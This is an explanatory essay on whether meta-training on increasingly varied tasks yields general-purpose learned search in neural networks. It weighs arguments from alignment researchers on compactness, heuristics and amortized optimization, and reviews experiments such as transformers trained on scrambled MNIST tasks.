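# Would training on ever more varied tasks produce general learned search?

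## General-purpose search, meta-training and the two readings of failure

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is the branch of machine learning in which researchers train a model on many tasks so that it acquires a procedure for handling new ones. Ordinary training produces a neural network (a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights) that does one job, such as labeling photographs. A meta-learned network should be able to learn new jobs, such as labeling something unfamiliar after seeing a few labeled examples, or finding a route when given a map and a destination. Jürgen Schmidhuber wrote about the idea as early as 1987.

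These networks tend to do well on tasks that resemble their training tasks, and they often fail on tasks that don't. Researchers disagree about why. Some think training has so far used too few tasks, models that are too small and too little compute (processing power), and that the failures will fade as all of these grow. Others think the network's design or the way people train it sets a limit that extra tasks won't lift. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) ask whether transformers, the network design behind today's language models, search badly because of a lack of data, a lack of parameters or a fundamental limit of the architecture.

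### What counts as general-purpose search

The most valuable thing that varied training might produce is a general ability to plan. The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this general-purpose search in *What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022). He defines it as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or does well on the goal.

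A planner can search by applying one constraint at a time, with each constraint ruling out a huge number of plans at once. Many people instead picture search as generating complete plans and throwing away the bad ones. Wentworth's counterexample is planning a trip to the grocery store. There are a dozen stores around town, so the planner can leave the choice of store until late. The calendar is tight, so the planner looks there first and finds an open slot. The store should then be near whatever comes just before or after that slot. But frozen food has to go straight home, so the slot should be at the end of the day. The planner makes these choices without ever comparing two whole trips.

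This is efficient because one constraint can rule out many candidates at once. A plan made of 20 yes-or-no decisions has about a million versions (2 to the power 20), and a constraint that settles ten of those decisions leaves 1,024. *Searching for Search*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, explains that narrowing 2 to the power N candidates to one takes N bits of optimization, and that a searcher can get many of those bits from constraints before it looks at any finished candidate.

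Textbook algorithms work similarly. A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard method for finding routes, would plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle by finding routes to points along the way, such as Sacramento or Portland, rather than listing every possible drive. It uses a rule of thumb like straight-line distance to decide which of these routes to extend. The rule of thumb comes from relaxation, which means ignoring some of the constraints (in a maze, the walls), solving the easier problem that remains, and using its solution as a guide to the real one. Relaxation works on groceries as well as mazes, so a general searcher doesn't need a separate set of rules of thumb for every task. A* also accepts any start and any destination on the map. johnswentworth calls this property retargetability, and expects varied training to favor processes that have it.

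A general-purpose search must solve a broad range of problems, but not every problem. Planning is also only one part of problem-solving, along with gathering information, building a model of the situation and carrying out the plan. So an agent can fail in an unfamiliar place because it misunderstood its surroundings, even if its search works correctly.

Oliver Sourbut, commenting on the essay, thought the definition too loose. Inverting a matrix to fit a line through data takes in a problem and returns the best answer without weighing alternatives. Sourbut would rather not call this search, but the definition includes it unless the phrase "a fairly broad range" already rules it out. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is stricter, counting a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally through a set of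 options for those that score well on an objective that the system itself explicitly represents. By that standard, a bottle cap is not an optimizer even though it keeps water in a bottle very reliably, since the person who designed it did the optimizing.

The looser definition is practical because experimenters can apply it without examining the network's internals. They give the network a problem and check whether its plan works. However, a large store of memorized answers will pass for search as long as the problems stay within the range it covers. Whether the definition can distinguish search from memorization therefore depends almost entirely on how broad the "broad range" of problems is, and the natural way to test this is with tasks unlike the training tasks.

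### Meta-training as two nested loops

*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) explains the method with an imaginary robot chef. Every kitchen has a different layout, and training the robot from scratch in each customer's kitchen would be slow and possibly dangerous. Meta-training instead uses a large collection of practice kitchens to teach the robot how to learn its way around a new one.

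Two loops do this, one inside the other. The outer loop draws a task from the meta-training distribution, which is the set of training tasks and how often each comes up. In the inner loop, the robot works on that task for a while, opening cupboards, remembering where things are and cooking. The outer loop scores the result, adjusts the network's parameters so that the inner loop would have done slightly better, then draws another task. The outer loop stops for good when meta-training ends, so only the inner loop runs in the new kitchen.

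Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, write the outer loop's target for a labeling problem as

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{D\sim p(D)}\Big[\sum_{j}\ell\big(f_\theta(D_{1:j-1},x_j),\,y_j\big)\Big]$$

Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce J. Each task D is drawn from the distribution p(D) and consists of a sequence of items with their labels. The network f predicts the label of item j after receiving the j − 1 labeled items before it, and ℓ measures how wrong the prediction is.

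The average in J covers only tasks drawn from p(D). Two networks can therefore have the same J even if one handles unfamiliar tasks well and the other fails on them, and the outer loop does not favor the first. Any ability to handle tasks beyond the training tasks is a by-product. Beck and colleagues note that meta-training makes adaptation faster, but it requires much more training data and the result may generalize less, because meta-training fits the learning procedure itself to the training tasks.

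### Three kinds of trained system, and how far each is a search

**Learned optimizers.** The rule for changing a network's parameters during training is usually a hand-written formula, such as Adam, which calculates how far to move each parameter from how the error responds to it. A learned optimizer replaces the formula with a trained network. In *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026), a small network takes in measurements about each parameter, including a running record of how the error has responded to it, and outputs the change to make. The inner loop uses this rule to train another network for a series of updates. The outer loop adjusts the rule to reduce that network's average error over the series.

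A whole training run is clearly a search through possible parameter settings, but the learned rule is harder to classify. *Selection vs Control*, an essay on what people mean by optimization, separates processes that try many options and keep the best from processes that steer along a single path, as a guided missile does. It adds that a good search includes some steering, because each try takes effort and something must decide what to try next. A learned optimizer has learned that steering, while the training run around it tries out the options.

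**In-context learners** improve at a task from examples or experience in their input, while their weights stay fixed. Kirsch and colleagues describe one as a function that takes a set of labeled examples and a new item and predicts the item's label. They count it as a learning algorithm only if its predictions improve as the set grows. Language models learn in context whenever a user shows them a few worked cases. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing role for learning during use in a field that long concentrated on learning during training.

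The case for calling this search is the weakest of the three. The network could improve with more examples just by working out which of its familiar tasks it is facing. Kirsch and colleagues call that task identification, and reserve "general-purpose" for learners that also improve on tasks significantly different from any in training. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, another essay from Conjecture, distinguishes direct optimizers, which compute an answer on the spot like a chess program exploring moves, from amortized ones, which apply a learned mapping from problems to answers. An in-context learner is amortized by construction, though its mapping could contain a direct optimizer if that were the best way to get the answers right.

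**Networks trained to plan.** Saparov and colleagues train a transformer directly on search. They give it a list of one-way connections between points, along with a start and a goal, and train it to name the next point on a path to the goal. They grade each problem by its lookahead, the number of steps a solver must search ahead to choose the right next step. The lookahead is one if the wrong branch at a fork dead-ends after one step, and ten if both branches run on for ten steps.

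A transformer performs a fixed number of sequential operations for each prediction, which limits how much it can search between one output and the next. One way around this limit is to have it write out intermediate steps. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, study transformers that write out a depth-first search, in which they move to an unvisited point, back up when there is none, and repeat until they reach the goal. This is search, but only over graphs, and it remains to be shown that transformers can learn general-purpose search this way.

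### What "more training tasks" can mean

Suppose a laboratory has meta-trained a network on a thousand mazes and wants to scale up. It could generate a million mazes of the same kind, add other sorts of puzzle, or keep the number of mazes fixed and make them harder, with longer dead ends. It could also leave the tasks alone and enlarge the model, or use more compute to train for longer or to run the inner loop longer on each new task. People use "scale" for all of these, but progress along one doesn't necessarily bring progress along another.

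In graph search, generating more problems can add almost no hard ones. When Saparov and colleagues generated graphs in a simple random way, most had a lookahead of one or two, and longer lookaheads were exponentially rarer. They had to build a different generator to get many hard problems.

A training set can also contain many tasks but few task families, and this is the distinction that matters most in the dispute about failures. A task family is a set of tasks that share rules and differ only in details. The standard example is *Meta-World* (2019), a collection of 50 simulated jobs for a robot arm. Reaching for a puck at different spots changes only a few numbers, which the benchmark calls parametric variation, whereas opening a window is a different kind of task. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Based on Self-Supervised Task Representation Learning* (2023) makes the same distinction for a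 simulated running robot, where running at different speeds is one family and running to a given place belongs to another.

A network may face a new task from a known family, such as a puck in a position it has never seen, or a task from a held-out family, from which it saw no tasks in training. Success on the first is weak evidence of success on the second. Meta-World reports that earlier tests of meta-reinforcement learning consisted almost entirely of the first kind. *Meta-World+* (2025), a revision of the benchmark, reports that current methods still struggle more with new families than with new positions, and notes how few families there are to train on. The benchmark's 2,500 tasks come from only 50 families, with 50 variants each, so a graph of error against "number of tasks" will look quite different depending on whether a researcher adds families or variants.

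The boundary is a matter of degree. *Graceful task adaptation with a bi-hemispheric RL agent* (2024) sorts Meta-World's tasks into three tiers: training tasks with changed parameter values, training tasks with a small qualitative change, such as an added wall, and tasks entirely unlike the training ones. A held-out family must also share something with the training families, or no learner could be prepared for it. Opening a window is a fair test for a robot arm trained on puck tasks because the arm and its controls are the same, whereas predicting the weather would not be a fair test.

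### The two readings, stated exactly

Let E(N) be the error on a fixed set of held-out task families after training on N tasks. The network design and training method also stay fixed, while model size and compute grow with N so that neither is the bottleneck.

On the scale reading, E(N) falls towards zero as N grows (or, where the tasks contain pure chance, towards the error of the best possible solver). On the ceiling reading, E(N) falls for a while and then levels off at some value above zero, and only a change of architecture or training method will bring it lower. A convenient way to write both is

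$$E(N)=c+aN^{-b}$$

with a and b positive. The scale reading is c = 0; the ceiling reading is c > 0. Both predict that more tasks help. If a new architecture abolishes a stubborn failure that more tasks had left in place, that is a point for the ceiling reading, even though the failure has gone.

An invented example shows how hard it can be to tell them apart. Suppose a network fails on 60, 40 and 30 percent of held-out tasks after training on 10, 100 and 1,000 tasks. A curve that levels off at 20 percent passes through all three points, because the distance above 20 halves each time (40, 20, 10). A pure power law, with c = 0, multiplies the error by the same factor at each step, so one drawn through the first two points gives 26.7 percent at the third rather than 30.

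| Training tasks | Levels off at 20% | Pure power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 60 |
| 100 | 40 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 26.7 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 17.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 21.3 | 7.9 |

At a thousand tasks, the curves are only about three percentage points apart. Scoring the network pass or fail on 200 held-out tasks gives a standard error of about the same size, or larger if tasks from the same family tend to fail together. The curves are even harder to tell apart if the power law doesn't have to pass exactly through the first two measurements, because the best-fitting power law misses each of the three measurements by less than two points. At a million tasks the curves are 13 points apart and easy to distinguish, but that test requires building a million tasks.

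The scale reading could also be true but of little use. The power law in the table approaches zero error, but it reaches 1 percent only at around 125 billion tasks. The exponent b may therefore matter as much as c when deciding what to build next.

E(N) may not be smooth either. johnswentworth suggests that a system's ability could jump rapidly if it discovers general-purpose search partway through training. The error might then stay flat across several tenfold increases in N before dropping, and anyone who had fitted a curve to the flat stretch would have wrongly reported a ceiling on performance.

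## Arguments that broad training selects for search, and arguments that it does not

Such a jump can happen only if training tends to find general-purpose search. The outer loop doesn't require search, since a big enough collection of special-purpose tricks could reach the same training error as a planner. Many different networks could have low error, so the theoretical dispute is about which of them training is likely to produce.

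### Variety and compactness

In an essay, johnswentworth argues that training on varied problems favors search. A network can learn a separate trick for each kind of problem or one method that works on all of them. The tricks take up more room with each new kind of problem, while the method stays about the same size.

As an invented example, suppose a general planner takes 500 parameters and a trick for one kind of puzzle takes 20. With fewer than 25 kinds of puzzle, a separate trick for each takes fewer parameters than the planner. With 100 kinds, the tricks take 2,000 parameters and the planner still takes 500. The comparison depends on the number of kinds rather than the number of puzzles, because a million mazes of one kind need only one trick.

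Compactness matters because training starts from random parameter values. A solution that uses few parameters leaves the rest free to take any value, so many more settings of the network implement it. If each parameter a solution uses must fall within one particular tenth of its range, a planner that uses 500 parameters occupies a fraction $10^{-500}$ of all possible settings, and a collection of tricks that uses 2,000 occupies $10^{-2000}$. A process that picked at random from the settings that work would therefore practically always pick the planner.

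Hubinger and colleagues had already argued in 2019 that broad training favors search because search is more compact than a collection of specialized tricks. One objection is that efficient search needs rules of thumb, or heuristics, which seem as specialized as the tricks they would replace.

### How relaxation makes a rule of thumb

In johnswentworth's essay, heuristics come automatically from relaxing the problem. One example is a small maze where S is the start, G is the goal, # marks a wall, and each move goes one square up, down, left or right.

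```
.  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  S  .  #  .  G
.  .  .  #  #  .  .
```

A* scores each square by adding the steps taken to reach it to an estimate of the steps remaining, and it always extends the square with the lowest score. The estimate ignores the walls, so it is the number of columns plus the number of rows between the square and the goal. From S, the estimate is four.

The square to the right of S scores 4 (one step taken and an estimated three to go). The other three neighbors of S score 6, so A* goes right. Walls block the squares ahead and below, so the only new square is the one above, which scores 6 (two taken and an estimated four to go). Four squares now tie. If ties go to the square nearest the goal, A* picks the new one, follows the top row past the wall and comes down to G. It has examined six squares, whereas a search that spreads evenly from S examines 15 before it settles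 on a route. Ignoring walls never makes a route longer, so the estimate never exceeds the true distance, which guarantees that no route is shorter than A*'s six steps.

The recipe still works if someone moves the walls or the goal. But Leon Lang, commenting on the essay, doubted that "relax the problem" is a clear instruction. The solver must already see the problem as a set of separate constraints and know which ones to drop. In the maze, a person did both. A network would have to learn to do them, and the existence of A* doesn't show that it can.

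A planner can also work without generating new heuristics, because heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. Someone with a crowded calendar can start by looking for a free slot whether they are planning a grocery trip, a workout or a vacation. Limits on time, money and movement apply to nearly everything a person does in the same surroundings. A network that faces new goals in a familiar environment could therefore succeed by reusing old heuristics that would fail elsewhere, so its success is weak evidence of general-purpose search.

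Wentworth's last argument is that search problems contain smaller search problems, as planning a drive to Seattle includes planning how to reach Sacramento. A retargetable planner can use the same search on these smaller problems, so it has some advantage even when training uses only one destination.

### Whether unfamiliar situations force the issue

Thane Ruthenis thought johnswentworth had left out a more direct pressure toward search. Agents in the real world often face new problems, whose answers they could not have memorized. If failure is fatal, only agents that can work out an answer survive. Ruthenis suspects that human intelligence arose from an extreme version of this, in which whole environments were new, and sees something similar in machine learning, where training mostly avoids repeating examples. johnswentworth agreed that he had left out something important.

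How much this adds depends on whether the task families are new or only the instances within them. A network that never sees the same maze twice can't memorize routes, but it can learn regularities in how the program generates mazes, so training favors a good maze solver. The outer loop still scores the network only on families it can sample. A laboratory could get closer to Ruthenis's condition by using each family once and scoring only the first attempts, though it would need an enormous supply of families.

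Jacob Cannell went further in the same discussion, calling it "nearly tautological" that sufficient training will find a general search algorithm. He argued that modern machine learning is a search through possible circuits, that those circuits include general search algorithms, and that such algorithms are useful. The weak point is the word "sufficient", because a particular architecture can express only some circuits, and gradient descent, the standard method of repeatedly adjusting all the parameters to lower the error, may not reach the useful ones. Anyone who holds the ceiling reading could accept Cannell's premises about circuits in general and still deny that a given transformer, trained in a given way, will ever learn general search.

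### Fixed compute, small weights and missing loops

Ivan Vendrov makes the main objections in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022). He and Wentworth disagree partly about what counts as search. Both include A*, but Vendrov counts a process as search only if it evaluates many candidates. He would call a person who weighs a few dozen options "not very search-like", while human planning is Wentworth's main example of search.

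The substantive objection is that the shortest program is often very inefficient to run. Bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order, is about as short as a sorting program can be, but it needs 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items. A network has a fixed amount of computation and memory for each answer. Vendrov gives the example of 50 sequential steps, each with 100 million multiplications and additions, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Whatever the network uses for search, it can't use for better heuristics, so the best network within these limits may well be "a diffuse bundle of heuristics". Vendrov allows that search may work better in domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes, because heuristics save little there.

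In comments on johnswentworth's essay, Vendrov also disputed that training finds compact solutions. Engineers commonly use weight decay, which shrinks the weights throughout training, but this produces a network with a small sum of squared weights (a low norm), which isn't the same as a short program. A hundred weights of 0.5 add only 25 to the sum, compared with 100 for a single weight of 10, so a low norm is compatible with a large number of small heuristics. Vendrov added that if large networks held compact solutions, it should be possible to copy GPT-3 into a network 10 to 100 times smaller. Vendrov estimated in 2022 that the limit was a factor of about two before performance fell dramatically.

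Lucius Bushnaq replied that low norm and short description may be nearly equivalent. Bushnaq's calculations concern how far a trained network's parameters can move before its error rises. They can move further when the network computes fewer independent features, and a penalty on large weights should reduce the number of features by limiting how much information the network's parts exchange. On GPT-3, Bushnaq argued that a solution already occupies an enormous region of parameter space if the parameters can move along half of all directions without raising the error. These free directions may also be mixtures of many parameters, in which case deleting individual parameters would not exploit them. Bushnaq had not yet formalized the step about information and wasn't sure that the resulting measure was program length. Vendrov said that a proof of equivalence would settle the point.

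There is a little evidence for Bushnaq's view. *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity* reports support for the idea that learning is a form of compression, using networks whose weights can take only two values. But these networks are very different from transformers, and a simple network doesn't necessarily search.

The objection about recursion is more specific to transformers. In a standard transformer, information passes through a stack of layers once, and each layer has its own weights. *Searching for Search* explains that if a search needs to evaluate positions at five points in the stack, the network has to learn the evaluation routine five times. This removes most of the saving that the compactness argument expects from reusing one routine. A recurrent network keeps the saving because it applies the same weights repeatedly. So does a transformer that writes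 out intermediate steps, since each step is another pass through the same weights.

Despite these objections, Vendrov ended up partly agreeing with Wentworth. Vendrov wrote that the existence of general methods for making heuristics was a strong argument, and a reason to expect something like A* inside trained networks despite the computation needed to run it. But Vendrov maintained the objection about recursion as it applied to transformers.

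### Many small routines

A network could combine search with heuristics. *Searching for Search* raises the possibility that transformers use "a giant bag of heuristics" and nothing that should be called search. Some readers who replied to it expected a mixture, with many snippets of specialized search that switch on in suitable contexts. One of them described a spectrum in which heuristics become less useful as the data becomes more varied, so the model relies on search for more of its work, perhaps eventually for all of it.

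This fits the scale reading, but without the sudden jump that Wentworth suggested. Held-out error would fall gradually as one routine after another became more general. It fits the ceiling reading equally well if the progression stops partway. General-purpose search could also take too much computation to use on most problems, even for a network that has it. In that case, a mostly heuristic network might be the better design, and its failures on new task families would be a tradeoff for its speed.

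### Computing an answer or recalling one

The difference between direct and amortized optimizers gives a reason to expect failures of this kind. Beren Millidge sets it out mathematically in *Deconfusing direct vs amortized optimization* (2022). With x for the problem, y for an answer and R for how good the answer is, the two kinds come to

$$y^*(x)=\arg\max_y R(x,y)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \phi^*=\arg\min_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[L\big(y^*(x),f_\phi(x)\big)\big]$$

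The formula on the left requires a new calculation for every x. In the formula on the right, training adjusts the parameters φ of a network f until its outputs are close to known good answers over a collection of problems D, where L measures how far off they are. After training, solving a new problem takes one run of the network. The *Tutorial on Amortized Optimization* reports a speedup of many orders of magnitude and attributes it to structure that similar problems share.

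A chess program that searches needs only the rules and a great deal of compute, and it plays better with more compute. An amortized player has to be trained on millions of games, and its play in unusual positions depends entirely on how well its learned mapping from positions to moves generalizes beyond those games. Millidge thinks current networks almost certainly cannot generalize arbitrarily far, and that this may be a limit of learned mappings in general. More compute helps the network fit its training data more closely, but that doesn't help if the data doesn't contain the answer. Millidge gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100. A perfect model of today's internet would produce what people today imagine such a book might say.

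Chess also shows how far amortization can go. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya et al., 2026) reviews an experiment that trained transformers on 10 million games, using the engine Stockfish 16 to supply the value of positions or moves. The largest transformer, with 270 million parameters, solved 95.4 percent of a set of chess puzzles that were not in its training data, without an external search program. It reached a tournament rating of 2299, compared with 2711 for Stockfish at 50 milliseconds a move. A model about half its size, with 136 million parameters, was rated only about 40 points lower. These results cover one task family, and the remaining gap to Stockfish could be due to size, data or architecture.

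Millidge thought amortized training was unlikely to produce a powerful direct optimizer inside a network, because a network runs for a fixed number of steps. There is now evidence that a modest version can form. Genewein and colleagues describe studies which found that the middle layers of Leela Chess Zero, another chess network, represent future board positions. Engineers can also combine amortized and direct optimization. AlphaGo used a learned mapping to suggest moves and a search to check them, and Millidge expected advanced AI to be a similar hybrid, built mainly on amortization.

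### Whose surprise counts

A laboratory that trains on more and more task families will eventually train on something close to its test. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) addresses this by distinguishing system-centric generalization, which is success in situations new to the system, from developer-aware generalization, which is success in situations new to both the system and its developers. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by checking every continuation has neither, because its author did the generalizing and knows in advance that the program covers every board. A perfect search algorithm can therefore lack both kinds of generalization.

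Chollet also grades generalization by how unfamiliar the situation is. Local generalization covers new examples from known tasks, such as unseen photographs of cats and dogs. Broad generalization covers a wide category of related tasks, including situations the developers could not foresee, as when a robot makes coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalization covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. The 50 varied positions of a Meta-World task mostly test local generalization.

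Chollet argues that unlimited training data lets developers raise a system's skill as much as they like without improving its ability to learn. This is a problem for measuring E(N), because developers who know the held-out families can add similar families to the training set. The error will then fall towards zero for a reason that has little to do with general-purpose search. Chollet proposes testing on tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen. His benchmark, ARC, does this with colored-grid puzzles that each follow a different rule.

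*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, January 2026) accepts that AI can reliably take over a domain if its training data covers the necessary knowledge and something can check its answers, but argues that AI's reasoning is tied to that knowledge in a way that human reasoning isn't. The report also previewed ARC-AGI-3, a version with interactive tasks that require exploration and planning. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) cites NVIDIA's announcement on August 21, 2026 that its AVO system had reached 100 percent on it. That score refutes any claim that such tasks are out of reach for AI. But NVIDIA presented it as a demonstration of an agent architecture, and it doesn't show how much of the result came from broader training.

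### Training on every possible program

What if a laboratory could train on everything? There is an ideal version of this, called Solomonoff induction, which predicts a sequence by considering every program that could have produced it. It gives a sequence x the weight

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where U is a universal machine (one that can run any program), the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. A program that is ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. To predict the next symbol, the method compares the weights of the possible continuations. If the true source is a program of K bits, the total squared error over an endless sequence is at most K ln 2, or about 69 for a 100-bit source. No computer can carry this out exactly, because there are infinitely many programs and some never stop.

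In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks to approximate Solomonoff induction. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained the networks to predict the outputs, which were up to 256 symbols long. Each network processed 64 million sequences. In theory, the predictor with the lowest error on such data approaches Solomonoff induction as the number of samples grows and the limits on the programs rise. The proof assumes that the network can represent that predictor and that training will find it, assumptions the paper calls unrealistic.

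Larger networks predicted the programs' outputs better, and longer programs were harder to predict. The team then tested the networks on 15 algorithmic tasks that had not been in training, such as reversing a string. The paper describes the transformers' increase in accuracy as small. Training therefore did transfer to held-out task families, but only modestly, even though the training data could in principle contain any computable pattern.

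A second experiment used simpler data, for which the best possible predictor is a known algorithm. Large transformers matched it almost perfectly on sequences of 256 symbols, the length they had trained on. On sequences of 1,024 symbols they failed, while LSTMs, an older recurrent design, got worse only gradually. The known algorithm works at any length, so the transformers had learned to produce its answers without learning the algorithm itself. Genewein and colleagues attribute the failure to the way transformers encode position, and conclude that outside the training distribution, architecture determines what a network does. Training on longer sequences might have fixed the failure at 1,024, but it would still be unclear whether the transformers could handle sequences longer than those.

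Genewein and colleagues also report much stronger transfer at larger scale. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only on text, compressed image data to 48 percent of its original size, compared with 61.7 percent for the standard image format PNG. Compression measures prediction because data that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. Text-trained transformers with up to 3.2 million parameters made the same images larger. Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers*, trained small models on several types of data at once and found that transfer to unseen types was generally weak. This favors scale as the explanation, although the large models' training data was also different and more varied. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether such transfer comes from the architecture or from broad data, which would mean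 the new tasks were already familiar.

Even with ideal data, a network that is nearly perfect on average can be very bad at particular tasks. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) gives the example of a network that matches the ideal predictor except after one opening, which has a probability of one in a million. After that opening, the network guesses the next 1,000 binary symbols at random. This adds at most a thousandth of a bit to the average loss per sequence, which would barely affect training. But in an environment where every sequence starts with that opening, the network does no better than chance on those 1,000 symbols every time.

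More generally, if the network's average excess error is η and a task has weight w in the training mix, the extra error on that task can be as large as about η/w. Li and Teng prove that this is the worst case and that no tighter bound holds in general. The error on any one task still goes to zero as η does, so the result doesn't establish a ceiling on performance. But η has to fall well below w before the error is sure to be small, and under the Solomonoff weighting, w halves with every extra bit of complexity, so progress on complicated tasks could be extremely slow. Li and Teng's results support giving rare but important task families more weight in training, which is easier if someone knows in advance which ones will matter.

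*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites Sterkenburg's finding that no computable approximation can have any of Solomonoff induction's optimality properties. A trained network is computable, so no amount of training can give it the guarantee for all sources, though it can still do well on the sources people care about.

Prediction isn't planning, and for planning the ideal case looks rather different. Achille and Soatto (2026), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, start from an old result that a universal solver already exists for any problem whose answers a program can check. Its running time satisfies

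$$T_U(x)\le 2^{\ell(A)}\,T_A(x)$$

where A is the best specialized solver for the task and ℓ(A) is its length in bits. If A is 100 bits long and takes a microsecond, the universal solver may need 40 quadrillion years. General-purpose search in the literal sense thus needs no training at all. What training can add is speed, and Achille and Soatto prove that each bit of information that the training data shares with a solution can halve the time needed to find it.

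They also prove that the speed-up is limited by the complexity of the process that generated the data. Their solver would have nothing to learn from data sampled from Solomonoff's weighting. This doesn't contradict the transfer that Grau-Moya and colleagues found, because the solver in the theorem has the weighting built in and an untrained transformer doesn't. But it suggests that random programs are poor training data for learning planning shortcuts. Human mathematics and code are narrower, and their problems have far more in common with the ones people want solved.

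### Which premises experiments can test

The claim that variety favors general methods is the easiest to test. A researcher can hold the total number of training tasks fixed, spread them over more and more families, and measure the error on families left out of training. If the error stays the same, variety doesn't have the effect that Wentworth's argument assumes. A second test, based on Vendrov's exception, would compare training on randomized mazes with training on mazes full of exploitable regularities. Search should appear sooner with the randomized mazes.

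Nathan Helm-Burger, another commenter on johnswentworth's essay, proposed testing whether an agent can generate new heuristics in a targeted way or only reuses a few old ones. This would mean changing the environment so that the old heuristics mislead. A network that fails this test may still handle any number of new goals in its original environment.

If the recursion objection is right, a recurrent network should solve longer problems than a standard transformer of similar size trained on the same tasks. If both fail at the same length, missing loops aren't the explanation. Extra running time can also help distinguish direct from amortized optimization, since a direct optimizer should keep improving with more steps.

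Looking inside the network is harder. *Searching for Search* gives the example of a probe, a small model trained to read a concept such as "king safety" from a chess network's internal activity. The probe may instead be picking up the number of pieces on the board, which tends to correlate with king safety. A probe that finds nothing is also inconclusive, because the network may store the concept in a form the probe can't read.

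Other premises can't yet be tested. Nobody can measure what share of a large transformer's possible parameter settings implement a planner, so the volume argument relies on evidence from small networks and on analogy. Cannell's claim is unfalsifiable as stated, because a network that doesn't search can always be called insufficiently trained.

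## Transformers trained on thousands of scrambled image datasets

In 2022, Kirsch and colleagues tested whether training on more tasks produces a more general method. They used image classification rather than planning, and trained transformers on up to 33 million scrambled versions of a single image dataset. Transformers trained on few versions memorized them, while those trained on thousands learned a method that also worked on new versions and on other datasets. This is early evidence for the scale reading, because the general method appeared only when both the number of tasks and the model were large enough.

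### How one dataset becomes millions of tasks

The main starting point was MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. To make a task from it, Kirsch and colleagues drew a random matrix A and a random reordering ρ of the ten labels, then applied them to every image x and label y:

$$D=\{(Ax_i,\ \rho(y_i))\}$$

The matrix A replaces each pixel value with a random mixture of all the pixel values, so the image looks like static. The reordering ρ might give every 3 the label 7 and every 7 the label 0. Both stay the same within a task and change between tasks.

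The transformer receives a sequence of 100 scrambled images, each with the correct label of the previous image, and predicts the label of each one. On a new task, the first prediction is a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right, because the labels are arbitrary. By the last image, the transformer has seen 99 labeled examples. Any improvement across the sequence comes from learning in context.

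Kirsch and colleagues also trained ordinary networks that received one image at a time and no examples. Larger networks could fit proportionally more tasks, but none could handle a new scramble. A single image does not show how a new task has reordered the labels, so these networks would have failed however many tasks they trained on.

### From memorizing to learning

With few training tasks, the transformer memorizes them. It does well from the first image of a familiar task and doesn't improve over the sequence. With more tasks, it uses the examples to identify which training task it has been given, so it improves over the sequence, but only on tasks from training. With more tasks still, it also improves on scrambles it has never seen, even those of a different dataset. Reaching this last stage took at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough model.

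The change from memorizing to generalizing can be abrupt. Kirsch and colleagues trained a small transformer 32 times at each of several task counts. At around 6,000 tasks, some runs memorized, others generalized, and almost none fell in between. With more tasks, every run generalized. The change was much smoother when they measured error on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same shift in several other settings, including linear regression and predicting draws from an urn.

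This is roughly what the compactness argument predicts, since a network of fixed size eventually has to switch from memorizing tasks to learning them. Strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can encourage grokking, in which a network switches from memorizing to generalizing long after its training error stops falling. But when Kirsch and colleagues tried three strengths of weight decay on transformers that had memorized 1,024 or 16,384 tasks, none began to generalize. Since some of these transformers had memorized 16,384 tasks, 8,192 isn't a universal threshold for the switch.

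All these tasks belong to one family, since they share a base dataset and differ only in A and ρ. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of adding families. It does show that training on thousands of variants of one family can be enough to produce a method that works outside it, provided the new tasks are similar enough.

### How far the test datasets are from the training tasks

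Kirsch and colleagues trained transformers on scrambled MNIST and tested them on scrambled versions of several datasets. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters, CIFAR-10 contains small color photographs of animals and vehicles, and SVHN contains house numbers photographed from the street. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on the 100th image.

| Learner | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
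|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 73.7 | 62.2 | 53.4 | 19.4 | 14.6 |
| VSML | 79.0 | 68.5 | 54.7 | 24.1 | 17.5 |
| SGD | 70.3 | 50.8 | 37.9 | 14.8 | 10.2 |
| LSTM | 25.4 | 28.1 | 18.1 | 12.1 | 11.1 |

VSML is an earlier meta-learned system made of many small LSTMs that share weights, a structure that makes the order of the inputs and labels irrelevant. The SGD (stochastic gradient descent) baseline is weak here. The version that worked best on MNIST was a linear classifier that Adam updated once per example.

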